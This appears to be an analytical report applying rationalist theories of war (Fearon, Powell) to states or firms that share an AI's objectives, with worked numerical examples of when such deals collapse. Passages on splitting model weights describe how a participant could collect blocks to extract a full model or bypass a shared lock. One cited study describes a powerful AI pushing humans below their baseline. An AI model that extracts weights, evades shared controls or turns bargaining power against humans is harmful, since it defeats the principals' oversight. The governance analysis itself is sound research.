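# Shifting power and the commitment problem in bargains over a shared AI's objectives

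## What is being bargained over, and between whom?

A shared AI is one AI system, or a line of successor systems, whose objectives several parties set by agreement. These parties, called principals because the AI acts on their behalf, might be states, companies or the co-founders of a single company. By sharing, they avoid paying twice for the same system and racing each other to finish it. But a principal that expects the AI to strengthen another may walk out or sabotage the project while it still can, even where both would do better by keeping the agreement. Political scientists know this problem from studying how wars start.

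This is called a commitment problem. A deal that everybody prefers to conflict fails because somebody will later have a reason to break it and cannot bind themselves now. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) gives an everyday example, in which a driver waiting for a parking space is blocking the drivers behind. The driver would let them past if they could credibly promise not to take the space.

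### Objectives and control

Developers shape a present-day language model's goals through training rather than entering them directly. They train the model on a very large body of text, then train it further by rewarding the behaviour they want. Several also write a long document describing the behaviour they intend, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution, and use it to guide the training. The dispositions the model acquires match the document only roughly. So an agreement on objectives would in practice be an agreement about a text and a training process. The principals would have to settle what the AI does when their instructions conflict, what it refuses to do to any of them, and who checks that the training followed the text.

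Theorists use a simpler model. Each principal has a utility function, which scores outcomes by how much that principal likes them, and the AI maximises a weighted sum, w₁U₁ + w₂U₂. The weights are the principals' shares in the objectives. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi supports fixed weights when the principals hold the same beliefs about the world. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, showed that the result fails when their beliefs differ. In their example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, each of whom values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. With fixed equal weights, the robot always halves the cake, because 20 + 20 is more than 30 + 0, and each gets 20. But if the robot gives the whole cake to whoever guessed the colour right, each expects 0.9 × 30 =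 27, so both prefer that arrangement in advance. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), an earlier version of the result, states the general rule that a principal's weight should shift in proportion to how well that principal's beliefs predict what the AI observes.

Once the cake turns out red, Bob gets nothing and would much rather go back to an even split, but the robot carries out the policy regardless. If Bob could take the robot home before the box was opened, or retrain it afterwards, the arrangement would be worth less to Alice from the start. Critch and Russell do not pursue this point.

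A share in control of the AI is different from a share in its objectives. Control means possessing the weights and the computing power that runs and trains the model, and having the right to retrain it. Whoever has the weights and enough computing power can retrain the model towards different aims, usually for a small fraction of the original cost. Two principals could therefore hold equal shares in the objectives while the data centre stands on the territory of one of them. The other's share would then last only as long as its partner kept its promise to honour it.

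### Who would share an AI, and in what form

The mildest motive for sharing governance is money. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) describes several actors who pool their data, computing power or research talent and want to be sure that the profits reach all of them. It also suggests that a firm might share governance with an outsider to prove that it complies with a norm or law.

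Critch and Krueger (2020) argue in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that competitors have less reason to race for control of how an AI technology is first used if several of them can steer the system than if only one can. Sharing also has to stay attractive, they note, because dissatisfied partners can leave and build competing systems. They suggest that two teams might ask a trusted third party who would probably win a race between them, and then merge on terms that give the likely winner slightly more influence. Each team's share would then depend on what it could get outside the agreement, which may change after the merger.

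The stakes are higher between states. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss the fear that one country's lead in AI could become a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could indefinitely secure the outcomes it prefers. They think it far from clear that such a lead is technically possible, but argue that a rival government that believes in it may be tempted to attack first, whether or not the belief is right. They also make it harder to say who the principals are. Companies build the leading American systems, but the government buys from them, and foreign governments may see the companies as an arm of the state even where the links are weak.

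The most developed plan for states to share an AI is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better precedent for artificial general intelligence (AGI) than the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN, because AGI would probably serve commercial purposes more than military or scientific ones. Under the "Intelsat for AGI" plan, the United States would run the project from day to day with 52% of the votes, and other member countries would have real influence over a small number of decisions. Forethought argues that this arrangement makes the plan more feasible and less likely to become bureaucratic. Its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* attributes most of the benefit of such a project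 to a monopoly on AGI development, in law or in fact, and to a check on the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship.

The second feature is a promise about how the strongest member will behave once it is much stronger, which is the kind of promise a commitment problem undermines. The philosopher William MacAskill (2026) published the plan in January, in *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, as something close to work in progress, from a line of research he did not intend to continue. As of October 2026, there is no public sign that any group of states has begun such a project.

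Others would leave development to ordinary companies and spread ownership through wide international shareholding, so that a share in the AI would be ordinary corporate stock. In a different family of proposals, states bargain over limits on AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sketches a coalition that would set and verify limits on AI research, development and deployment, with the United States and China as the initial members of its executive council. The parties would have no shared AI whose objectives they could bargain over, but the logic of shifting power can still apply to them.

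### Splitting the keys

Control could also be split by technical means, so that no principal can run or retrain the AI alone. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls this shared model governance, in which the AI can be trained or used only if all parties agree. Critch and Krueger describe the simplest version, a computer that executes nothing until each of several people enters a password. But this is only as secure as the machine that checks the passwords, and its owner may be able to bypass the check.

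Cryptography offers stronger protection. Several parties can compute jointly on data that none of them can read, or a machine can calculate on encrypted data, but both methods are too slow to be practical for very large models. A third method runs the model in a sealed area of a chip that even the chip's owner cannot inspect. In 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* still described using this method for shared governance as hypothetical.

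The fourth route is to split the model itself, giving each party a different portion of the weights. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) proposed this in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*. To assess its safety, they measured how much further training a party with one portion and all of the training data would need to recover the full model's performance. They tested this on image recognition and on game-playing agents. Recovery was harder for the game-playing agents, because the party trying to rebuild the model had no record of the original agent's play. The type and location of the missing weights mattered more than their number. They concluded that splitting might work in some settings where training is very expensive.

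*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026), from Pluralis Research, proposes a method meant to let many participants train a model together without any of them being able to take a full copy. Each participant holds one block of consecutive layers. The obvious attack is to keep leaving and rejoining under new names, receiving a different block each time, until one has them all. To stop this, neighbouring participants repeatedly change the weights where their blocks meet. One picks a random invertible matrix T and multiplies its outgoing weights V by it. The other multiplies its incoming weights U by the inverse, and both then discard T. Since VT · T⁻¹U = VU, the whole model computes what it did before, but blocks collected at different times no longer fit together.

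After 10,000 such changes, the models' performance was essentially the same, and making a change every 30 seconds added about 3% to response time. An attacker who combined mismatched blocks and repaired them by further training still needed at least 60% as much training text as training from scratch would take. The inventors ran these tests themselves, on models of roughly half a billion and one billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems. They also assume that any attacker controls only a small part of the total computing power. That assumption suits a crowd of volunteers much better than two states or two large companies, each of which holds half of the model and could perhaps afford to train the rest.

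Even a perfect lock would protect only the weights, and a departing partner would keep its staff, its chips and whatever it has learnt. A partner that holds a key can also veto the system's use. Critch and Krueger warn that partners might shut down their parts so often that the system becomes useless, and that the power to threaten a shutdown invites abuse once a society depends on the AI. They leave open whether a shutdown should need everyone's consent or only one principal's.

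### Why a break is a puzzle

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, put the underlying question sharply. War is costly, and both sides know it beforehand. So there should be some settlement that gives each side what it can expect from fighting plus part of what the fighting would destroy. It isn't enough, he argued, to list reasons why a war might look attractive to one side. An explanation has to show what stops the two from finding the bargain that both prefer. The same holds for partners in an AI, for whom "fighting" may mean litigation, seizure of the weights, sabotage or a rival project. (It may of course also mean fighting.)

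The rest of this report uses the following example. Principals A and B share an AI that is worth 1 in every period. If either breaks the agreement, each has an even chance of ending up with everything, and the break destroys a tenth of the value in that period and all later ones. Both know these numbers. In the model in *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006), a party that wins with probability p in a fight that destroys a fraction d of the prize can expect p(1 − d). A and B can therefore each expect 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 per period if the agreement is broken.

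This 0.45 is A's disagreement payoff, what A can secure by breaking the agreement, net of the costs of doing so. The two disagreement payoffs add up to 0.90 and the AI is worth 1, so a break would destroy 0.10, which is the bargaining surplus. Both parties do better than in a break if A gets more than 0.45 and less than 0.55. At either limit, one party gains and the other is no worse off. Bargaining power determines the division within this range. If B can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, B offers 0.45 and keeps 0.55, which gives B the whole surplus.

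An AI's objectives may not divide like money, since two principals may want incompatible things and the AI may be able to serve only one of them. Fearon allowed that indivisible stakes could in principle explain war, though he found this less convincing than his other explanations. Powell argues that indivisibility explains nothing by itself. A and B could toss a fair coin for the whole AI, and each would then expect 0.5, which is better than 0.45, because the coin toss destroys nothing. But the loser could refuse to accept the result. Powell compares this with arbitration, which saves both sides the cost of a trial only if the loser cannot go to court afterwards.

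Two explanations pass Fearon's test. One is private information: each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other doesn't, and each has a motive to bluff. The example rules this out by assuming that A and B agree on the odds. The other is the commitment problem, and to illustrate it the example must also assume that B will grow stronger. Perhaps B's engineers are learning faster, or the AI is more useful to B's industries than to A's. B is then the rising party and A the declining party. Suppose that B's chance of winning after a break goes from 50% to 70%. B's disagreement payoff becomes 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 and A's falls to 0.27. The surplus is still 0.10, so a deal that suits both still exists, but A's part of it now lies between 0.27 and 0.37. If A receives 0.5 today, it can foresee this drop.

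A acts preventively if it breaks the agreement now because B will be stronger later. It acts preemptively if it breaks the agreement because it thinks B is about to, and whoever moves first has the advantage. A company that copies the weights tonight for fear that its partner will lock it out tomorrow is acting preemptively, whereas copying them because the partner won't need it in three years would be preventive. The two may look identical from outside, but they need different remedies, since better access controls would reassure the company that fears a lockout and do little for the one worried about losing its importance. Fearon thought the usual account of preventive war was incomplete, because the rising party has every reason to avoid being attacked while it is weak and so should be willing to offer concessions, now and later, that make waiting worthwhile for the other side. Powell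 answers that B can credibly offer only so much, and that the deal fails when power shifts too far and too fast for the surplus to compensate A.

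## Why can a deal both sides prefer collapse when one expects to grow stronger?

A has little reason to rely on B's promise to take a small share next year if B will by then be able to take a large one. Fearon and Powell both build on this point and differ mainly in how generous their models allow the rising party to be once it is stronger.

### The peace that the weaker side will have to accept

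In Fearon's model of preventive war, a declining state attacks because it fears "the peace it will have to accept after the rival has grown ...", not because it expects the rival to attack later, as earlier writers had usually assumed. Fearon pointed out that a later war would be wasteful too, so it isn't obvious why the rival would start one, and in his model it never does. The rising side proposes a division of the stakes in every period, and the declining side either accepts it or fights. The winner of a fight takes everything from then on. The rising side's chance of winning increases once, between the first period and the second, and then stays constant. From the second period on, the rising side demands as much as it can without provoking a fight, and the declining side accepts because a war would by then bring it nothing better.

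In the first period, the rising side can offer at most everything at stake in that period to prevent a war. The declining side weighs this offer against the long run of poor terms that would follow. It attacks if δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning before and after the shift in power, c is the declining side's cost of fighting, and δ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of a payoff of 1 next period. When δ is close to 1, the right-hand side is close to zero, so a small shift in power is enough to cause an attack.

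Both sides in this model know the odds and each other's aims, and both would like to avoid the losses of a war. A could still break the agreement even if it thought B's leaders were entirely honourable, because B's stronger position next year would lead even decent leaders to ask for more. On Fearon's reading, the United States fought Iraq over Kuwait to stop Iraq from gaining a hold over the oil market, not because it feared that Iraq would invade the United States.

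His longer illustration is 1914. German and Austrian leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, which would let Russia push harder in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Austria would have had no way to enforce the promise later, and Fearon thinks the deal was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. (He doesn't claim that this logic produced the war by itself. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia.)

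The declining side also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight in the second period rather than accept worse terms, its bargaining position would not weaken and it would have no reason to attack in the first period. But both sides know in advance that it will do better by giving in once the second period comes.

### Powell's condition, line by line

A deal can collapse even if the rising party will later be as generous as it credibly can be. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, proved when this happens, and his 2006 article applied the result to war.

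In the earlier example, A and B share an AI worth 1 in every period. A break destroys a tenth of that value for good, and each side has an even chance of winning all of what remains. With a discount factor of 0.95, the AI's whole future is worth V = 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. (Powell calls this value B, but B is a party here.) M_A(t) and M_B(t) are the two sides' disagreement payoffs at time t, now counted over the whole future. Each is 0.5 × 0.9 × 20 = 9.

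1. From next period on, B can secure M_B(t+1) by breaking. It will accept no less than that, whatever it promises today.
2. So the most that A can expect from next period on is V − M_B(t+1), which is worth δ[V − M_B(t+1)] today.
3. In the current period, the most that B can give A is the whole benefit of the AI, which is 1.
4. A therefore breaks the agreement if M_A(t) > 1 + δ[V − M_B(t+1)].
5. The whole future consists of today's 1 plus the discounted rest, so 1 + δV = V. The inequality in step 4 becomes M_A(t) > V − δM_B(t+1).
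6. Rearranging, and subtracting M_B(t) from both sides, gives δM_B(t+1) − M_B(t) > V − [M_A(t) + M_B(t)].

The left side is the rise in B's disagreement payoff over one period, with next period's payoff discounted. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which here is 20 − 18 = 2. The deal fails if the rise exceeds the surplus.

| | B's chance rises to 0.7 | B's chance rises to 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
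| B's disagreement payoff next period | 12.6 | 10.8 |
| Rise in it, after discounting | 2.97 | 1.26 |
| Bargaining surplus | 2 | 2 |
| A's payoff from breaking now | 9 | 9 |
| The most A can get by waiting | 8.03 | 9.74 |

If the chance rises to 0.7, A breaks the deal, and B is worse off too. B gets 9 from the break, but would have kept almost 11 under an enforceable agreement that gave A slightly more than 9. The deal can hold if the chance rises only to 0.6, and the threshold is about 0.64.

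A can claim 9 now, and B can claim 12.6 next period, which is worth 11.97 today. These claims total 20.97, but there is only 20 to share.

The 9.74 in the table is the most A could get by waiting. If B can dictate terms from next period on, as in Fearon's model, A gets only its disagreement payoff of 7.2 from then on, and waiting is worth 1 + 0.95 × 7.2 = 7.84. A would then break the deal even though B's chance rises only to 0.6, since the largest rise A would accept is to about 0.53. If the two sides split the later surplus evenly, waiting is worth 8.79, which is still too little. A stays only if it expects at least about 61% of the surplus in later bargains. Powell's condition identifies deals that must fail, but whether the others survive depends on each side's bargaining power in later negotiations. A lasting veto over retraining might therefore be very valuable to A.

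Patience helps sustain a deal when conditions are stable but makes it harder to sustain when power is shifting. Powell notes that his inequality can never hold in a game that repeats unchanged, because nobody's disagreement payoff rises, and patient players can then sustain cooperation by threatening to withdraw it. When power is shifting, A would tolerate a rise to about 0.76 with a discount factor of 0.8, because it cares less about its lower payoffs later. As the discount factor approaches 1, the limit falls to about 0.61.

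Step 3 assumes that B can pay A only out of the AI itself. Powell observes in a later chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, that access to capital markets or outside aid eases the problem. In the case where B's chance rises to 0.7, the shortfall is 0.97, about one period's worth of the AI. If B has saved that much or can borrow it, B can pay A to stay and still end up with about 11 instead of 9. Many large companies and most rich states could probably find the money for an AI of ordinary commercial value, but they could not if the AI is worth more than everything else they own, which is roughly what people who worry about decisive strategic advantage expect.

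The chapter also shows that conflict is more likely when there is little to share today. An AI still in training is an extreme case because it yields nothing yet for B to hand over. If A and B's AI produces no benefits until next period, the largest rise that A can tolerate falls from about 0.64 to 0.61.

### One inequality behind several kinds of break

Powell also treats preemptive action as a power shift, although neither party need be growing stronger over time. Suppose that whichever of A and B strikes first wins with probability 0.6, and that a break destroys a tenth of the value. If A holds back, B gets the chance to strike first, and B's chance of winning rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Each party can expect 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 per period from striking first, and no division of 1 gives both of them that much. With this loss and patient parties, the deal fails once a party's chance of winning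 is more than about 11 percentage points higher when it strikes first than when the other does.

Fearon doubted that an advantage to moving first often causes wars by itself, since the European powers of 1914 had lived at peace for years with the same military technology. He thought it more plausible that the advantage shrinks the set of workable deals, so that some other difficulty is then enough to cause a war.

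The same inequality applies when the parties bargain over sources of power. A concession makes the rival stronger later, and if the next one would increase the rival's power by more than the surplus, the conceding party prefers to fight.

In his 2004 article, Powell also found the mechanism in models of coups, civil wars and party politics. The party-politics model, by Rui de Figueiredo, is perhaps the most useful for a shared AI. A party in office can write its policy into rules so rigid that its successors cannot undo them. This is wasteful because the party can no longer adapt the policy itself. A party that expects to stay in office therefore avoids it, but a party that rarely wins does it when it happens to be in office. By analogy, a principal that is briefly stronger might insist on objectives that nobody can revise instead of walking out, even though this would make the AI less useful.

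Powell thinks the direct evidence is strongest in this setting. De Figueiredo found that when American fiscal conservatives were politically weak in their state, they were significantly more likely to propose a line-item veto, which lets a governor strike individual items from a budget.

For wars, Powell is much less confident. He suspects that differences in economic growth shift military power too slowly to satisfy the condition, though he admits that it is very hard to find plausible numbers for such simple models. In the later chapter, he adds that a state can respond to bad news by spending more on weapons, which offsets some of the shift. For a shared AI, if a break destroys a tenth of the value, the required jump is something like 11 to 14 percentage points before the partners can next renegotiate. One unexpectedly strong model, trained by one partner alone, might be enough. A steady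 advantage in staff experience probably wouldn't be, and a gain that slow may leave the deal intact.

His 2006 article also describes a route to war that requires no shift in power. Deterring a rival costs something every year, and a state may prefer one war to paying forever. President Eisenhower wrote to his Secretary of State in 1953 that the indefinite cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some kind of dictatorship. Similarly, if A and B are patient and together spend more than a tenth of the AI's value on guarding against each other, at least one of them would do better by breaking the deal.

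### Objectives that cannot be split

Powell's argument that indivisible stakes are a commitment problem is more general than the coin toss in the running example. It applies to any costly way of settling a dispute, however complicated, and even to leaders who enjoy gambling, because they would still prefer a lottery with the same odds and no costs.

Suppose A wants the shared AI never to help design weapons, and B wants it to help on request. Only one of these rules can go into the document that guides training. Deciding by a single coin toss is worth 10 to each side beforehand, but the loser would refuse the result because it could still get 9 by breaking the deal.

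Tossing the coin again every period works better. The loser gets nothing this period but expects 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 from later tosses, so it stays. Turns could last two periods, which leaves the loser expecting 9.03, but not three, which leaves it expecting 8.57. So with equal and stable power, A and B can share even an objective that cannot be split, if neither has to wait long for another chance. The arrangement requires that the owners can retrain the AI cheaply and that the winner hands it over in good order, but a principal could use its turn to make the AI hard to retrain. And if B's chance of winning a break rises to 0.7, B will no longer accept a fair coin.

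Fearon suggests that people rarely use devices such as lotteries or taking turns, even where they would work. Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts, but before the Franco-Prussian War presumably nobody thought of having the two candidates for the Spanish throne take turns. He attributes this mostly to domestic politics. A government might likewise find it hard to explain to voters why the national AI follows a foreign power's rules every other year.

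### What would count as breaking?

Powell's result requires that the parties cannot commit to future divisions, that each can use some form of power to lock in an expected share, that using it destroys value, and that the shares they can lock in change over time. It is doubtful that partners in a shared AI can lock in a share. In the war model, a fight ends the contest for good, but the contest over a shared AI continues after one partner copies the weights and leaves.

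If A leaves with a copy and B's engineers keep learning faster, A gets 0.45 in the first period and 0.27 in each later period, which matches a 30% chance of winning. A's total is 0.45 + 0.95 × 5.4 = 5.58, far below the 8.03 that B could offer it to stay, so the case that ended in a break now ends in agreement. Expecting B to rise gives A a reason to break early only if the break stops the rise, or if A takes something that B's later progress cannot devalue. Sabotage or seizure of the only suitable data centre might stop B's rise. Customers who rarely switch suppliers might keep their value for A. A copy of today's model probably loses its value within a year or two, given how quickly new models have replaced old ones.

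The damage from breaking the deal matters about as much. If a break destroys 2% of the AI's value, A breaks whenever it expects B's chance to pass about 0.55. At 20% the threshold is about 0.79, and at 30% it is nearly 0.98, so hardly any shift in power would lead A to break the deal. Copying a file costs almost nothing, which suggests a small loss, but the loss should also include the second training run, the lost staff, the lawsuits and whatever the two sides lose by racing each other afterwards. If breaking the deal meant one state attacking another's data centres, the destruction could be enormous, which in this model makes the deal less likely to collapse.

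The calculation also treats each principal as a single person. Powell relaxes this assumption by modelling a state in which one faction is in charge, and the same could hold for a company. Suppose the group running A has an even chance of keeping control if A honours the agreement, and a 90% chance if A breaks away and wins. Whoever is in control keeps 80% of A's gains and leaves 20% to the other group. If A's share of the AI is half, the ruling group expects 0.25 per period from staying and 0.33 from breaking away, although A's total would fall from 0.5 to 0.45. Even the largest share that B would concede, 0.55, would give the group less than 0.28. So A breaks the agreement even though power has not shifted between A and B. I expect this to matter quite often, since the people who negotiate such agreements usually have careers that depend on them.

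### When the parties misjudge each other

So far both parties have known the odds. Suppose instead that B's chance will rise only to 0.6, but A believes it will rise to 0.7. A then breaks a deal that could have held. B would like to correct the mistake, but it would say the same thing if its chance were going to reach 0.7, so A learns nothing from the claim. This is Fearon's argument about private information, except that the rising party gains by looking weaker than it is, rather than stronger.

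B's words can persuade A only if they require a sacrifice that B would refuse to make if it were rising faster. Opening its laboratories to A's inspectors might be such a sacrifice, but it could also give away what B knows. Japan had a similar difficulty before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians' view without revealing how it planned to fight, which would have made the plan less likely to work.

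Both parties may also overrate their chances of winning a break. If A and B each put their own chance at 0.6, each wants at least 0.54 per period, and no division satisfies both, even if their relative power isn't changing.

But more accurate information can also make a deal collapse. If B's chance will reach 0.7, A stays in the agreement if it underestimates the rise and leaves if it learns the truth. Powell interprets the approach of war in 1939 similarly. After Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain became surer that he had aims it was unwilling to satisfy.

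### How does the fight end?

A commitment problem can explain why a fight starts without explaining why it would ever stop. In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) count 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, of which 67 ended while both sides could still have fought on. If the two sides could settle without solving the original commitment problem, it is hard to see how that problem caused the war.

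In one model, two players repeatedly bargain and then choose whether to fight, and a surprise attack on a player who expects peace improves the attacker's odds. Peace lasts only if each player can threaten a long enough war in response. But both want to settle as soon as they can, so neither can credibly threaten to fight for long. Each battle uses up resources, and eventually so little is left to win that the threat of a few more battles is enough to deter an attack.

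In one numerical example, each player starts with 30 units of resources and they dispute a prize of 12. Each battle costs both players 1 unit and carries an 18% chance that one side collapses. If neither collapses, they fight 12 battles and make peace in the thirteenth period, when 48 of the original 72 units remain. An equal split gives each 24, which is less than the 30 that either would have kept by handing over the prize at the start. The example is only an illustration, and it fits the record of negotiated endings poorly, because the players get through all 12 battles without a collapse only about 9% of the time.

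A dispute over a shared AI might not end through exhaustion, as a war can. War shrinks armies and treasuries, but a copied model loses nothing in a lawsuit, and each side may be improving its own copy during the dispute. If the AI gains value faster than the dispute destroys it, the gain from a successful surprise attack keeps growing, and each side would have to threaten an ever longer war to deter one.

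## What if the thing being divided is itself the source of power?

In the examples so far, B grew stronger for reasons outside the bargain, such as engineers who learn faster. But a larger share of the AI could itself make B stronger. A then has to consider both what it is giving up today and what the concession will let B demand later. States have long had this problem with territory, because land can bring military strength as well as wealth. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models the problem and suggests that firms dividing a market may face it too, if a firm with more customers does better in a price war.

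In the model, B usually takes the AI from A a little at a time, sometimes all of it, without A ever fighting. This contradicts two predictions that are easy to argue for. If giving up a little means giving up everything in the end, A might fight at the first demand, or both sides might refuse to move at all.

### How the game works

The model follows the rules of Fearon's model of preventive war, with B making the offers, except that the odds of winning now depend on the division. Let x be B's share before its new demand, so that A has 1 − x. If A fights, B wins with probability p(x). The earlier share sets the odds because B has had no time to use what it has just claimed. Fighting also causes each side a one-off loss. If A accepts the demand, the new division sets the odds for the next dispute.

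B wants to ask for as much as A will accept without a fight. So B picks the new share xₜ that makes the two sides of this equation equal, where c is A's cost of fighting and δ the discount factor:

(1 − p(xₜ₋₁))/(1 − δ) − c = (1 − xₜ) + δ[(1 − p(xₜ))/(1 − δ) − c]

The left side is what A gets by fighting now. The right side is what A gets by accepting, which is its remaining share for one period and then whatever a fight would bring it in the next. A can't expect more than that, because B will again leave it indifferent between fighting and accepting.

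If p(x) is continuous, meaning that a small change in shares changes the odds only slightly, B can always find a demand that A will accept. The demand may be negative, meaning that B gives A some of its own share. B prefers this to a fight because it keeps what the fight would have wasted. So the two never fight, even though B cannot promise to stop making demands. Fearon's result also assumes that the shares are finely divisible and that neither side enjoys gambling.

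### Three curves

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and fighting reduces A's payoff by 1, the value of the whole AI for one period. The AI's entire future is then worth 10. The results depend on the slope of p(x), which is how much B's odds improve as its share grows.

| | Slope 1 | Slope 0.5 | Slope 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B's odds with a share of x | x | 0.25 + 0.5x | 2x − 0.5, kept between 0 and 1 |
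| B's share one round after an even start | 0.51 | 0.518 | 0.505 |
| Where B ends after an even start | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Where B ends after starting at 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

With slope 1, A loses 0.01 of the AI each round. With half of the AI, A could fight for 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If it accepts 0.49, it gets 0.49 + 0.9 × 3.9, which is also 4. A's share falls by c(1 − δ)² each round, so it falls faster if fighting costs more and slower if the parties are more patient. Starting from half, A has a tenth of the AI left after 40 rounds. A fight would then bring it 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0, so it may as well hand over the rest.

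With slope 0.5, B's share settles at 0.7. A would then win a fight 40% of the time, so fighting is worth 3 to A, the same as keeping 0.3 forever. Each loss has cut A's share by more than its odds of winning, which has made A more willing to fight. If B starts with 0.9, it has to give some back to A. B ends up with more than half only because it makes all the offers, and with a discount factor of 0.99 its share would settle at 0.52.

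With slope 2, there is a tipping point where B's share is 0.4. From an even start, B's first gain is only half a percentage point, but each gain is about 5% larger than the one before, and A has nothing left within about 25 rounds. If B starts below 0.4, it loses ground until it has 0.1, a share too small for A to fight over. Even though a steep curve makes every concession dangerous, A can't credibly threaten to fight over a slice that is worth less to it than what it would lose by fighting.

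From an even start, A's total payoff is 4 in all three cases, because B always pushes A down to what A could get by fighting. The curves change only the timing. With slope 1, A collects its 4 over the first 40 rounds and gets nothing afterwards, while with slope 0.5 it keeps 0.3 indefinitely. These outcomes are equally good for A at a discount factor of 0.9, but a government that cares whether its country still has a say in 50 years would probably prefer the second.

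Fearon did not test any of this statistically. He noted that periods when attacking was easy should have favoured fewer, larger states, which fits some broad histories of Europe, but he also noted that his model has only two states.

### Who can propose a change?

With slope 1, A loses everything only because B makes the offers. If A made them, B would lose everything instead. The results for steep and flat curves depend less on the bargaining rules. Fearon proved that they hold roughly under any rules that let either side fight in every period, as long as shares move in one direction over time. Flat curves move the division towards the middle, while steep curves move it further from the middle once it is unequal enough. Near equality, the outcome with a steep curve still depends on the rules.

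He also conjectured, without proving it, that if both sides must consent to any change, a division will last whenever neither side would rather fight than accept it. Suppose a fight also costs B 1. Then with slope 1, every division would last. With slope 0.5, any division between 0.3 and 0.7 would last. With slope 2, any division between 0.4 and 0.6 would last, as would one so lopsided that the remainder isn't worth a fight. A veto wouldn't preserve any other division, because one side would rather fight than accept it. For the owners of a shared AI, the right to refuse retraining may therefore matter as much as the size of their share.

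### When the curve jumps

The peaceful result fails if a tiny change in shares greatly changes the odds of winning a war. In Fearon's example, two states have their capitals at opposite ends of a territory, with a river halfway between them. A state that holds all of its own bank can defend itself, but one that loses any part of it can be overrun.

Suppose that each state holds its own bank, that B would win a war 65% of the time, and that war costs each side 1. B can get 6.5 − 1 = 5.5 by fighting, which is better than keeping half forever for 5. A can get 3.5 − 1 = 2.5 by fighting. If A gives up even a narrow strip of its bank, it enjoys at most 0.5 for one period and then loses everything, so A fights instead. If B could commit to taking only 60%, B would get 6 and A would get 4, and both would be better off than in a war.

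The war here depends on B already being dissatisfied. If B's odds at the river were 50%, it would get only 4 from a war and would rather keep its half. A would still refuse to give up any of its bank, so the border would stay where it was. The river causes a war when power is moderately out of balance, but it also prevents the slow losses that A suffers on a smooth curve.

Powell's condition also covers this case. A deal fails when the rise in one side's disagreement payoff exceeds the bargaining surplus. Once across the river, B could get 10 − 1 = 9 by fighting, which is worth 8.1 today, a rise of 2.6 over its current 5.5. The surplus is 10 − 5.5 − 2.5 = 2, so the deal fails. On a smooth curve, B can always make a demand small enough to keep the rise within the surplus.

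Powell found one part of the result less robust. In Fearon's version, a war does its damage only once, so very patient parties give the loss little weight, and a jump in power of any size can cause a war. If a war instead destroys a fraction d of the prize for good, the result depends on who makes the offers. When the dissatisfied side makes them, a small jump can still cause a war. When the side that would lose power makes them, it keeps the surplus, which partly makes up for its lost power, so the jump must exceed d/(1 − d) to cause a war. If a war destroys a tenth of the prize, that threshold is again about 11 percentage points.

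Shares that come only in lumps have a similar effect, because every concession then noticeably changes the odds of winning a war. Fearon showed that patient parties will refuse to concede even the smallest lump. Roughly equal and extremely unequal divisions then stay as they are, while moderately unequal ones lead to war.

### What curve does a shared AI have?

There seems to be no published estimate of such a curve for AI, so what follows applies the model by analogy. A larger share of control could improve B's odds because B gets more time on the AI's chips and can run more experiments to develop a successor. If the AI also advises B's negotiators, B may plan better than A. B would also have more to take with it if it left, which would strengthen its bargaining position in the next negotiation even if it stayed.

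*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models a related bargain between humans and an AI. The two renegotiate after changes in the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power, and in how much humans would lose from conflict. In that model, an AI that doesn't care about humans and has strong bargaining power can push them below their baseline even while it depends on them completely. If the analogy holds, B's need for A's chips or data may not protect A.

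The curve would be fairly flat if either principal could buy a nearly equal AI elsewhere or rebuild one quickly. It would also be flat if the AI needed two keys to run and each principal held one, because B's position would then hardly depend on whether it received 40% or 60% of the profits. In either case, the principals can base the first division on their contributions without much fear that an uneven split will become more uneven over time.

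The curve would be steep if having a lead helps a side extend it, and steeper the longer the partners wait to renegotiate. Fearon gives a formula for smooth curves, p(x) = xᵃ/(xᵃ + (1 − x)ᵃ), whose slope at an even division is a. Suppose B has 55% of the computing power, and the AI helps each side improve it, so that the ratio between their capabilities squares every year. B's chance of winning a dispute is then 60% after one year, 69% after two and 83% after three. The slope at an even division is 2 if the partners renegotiate every year and 8 if they renegotiate every three years.

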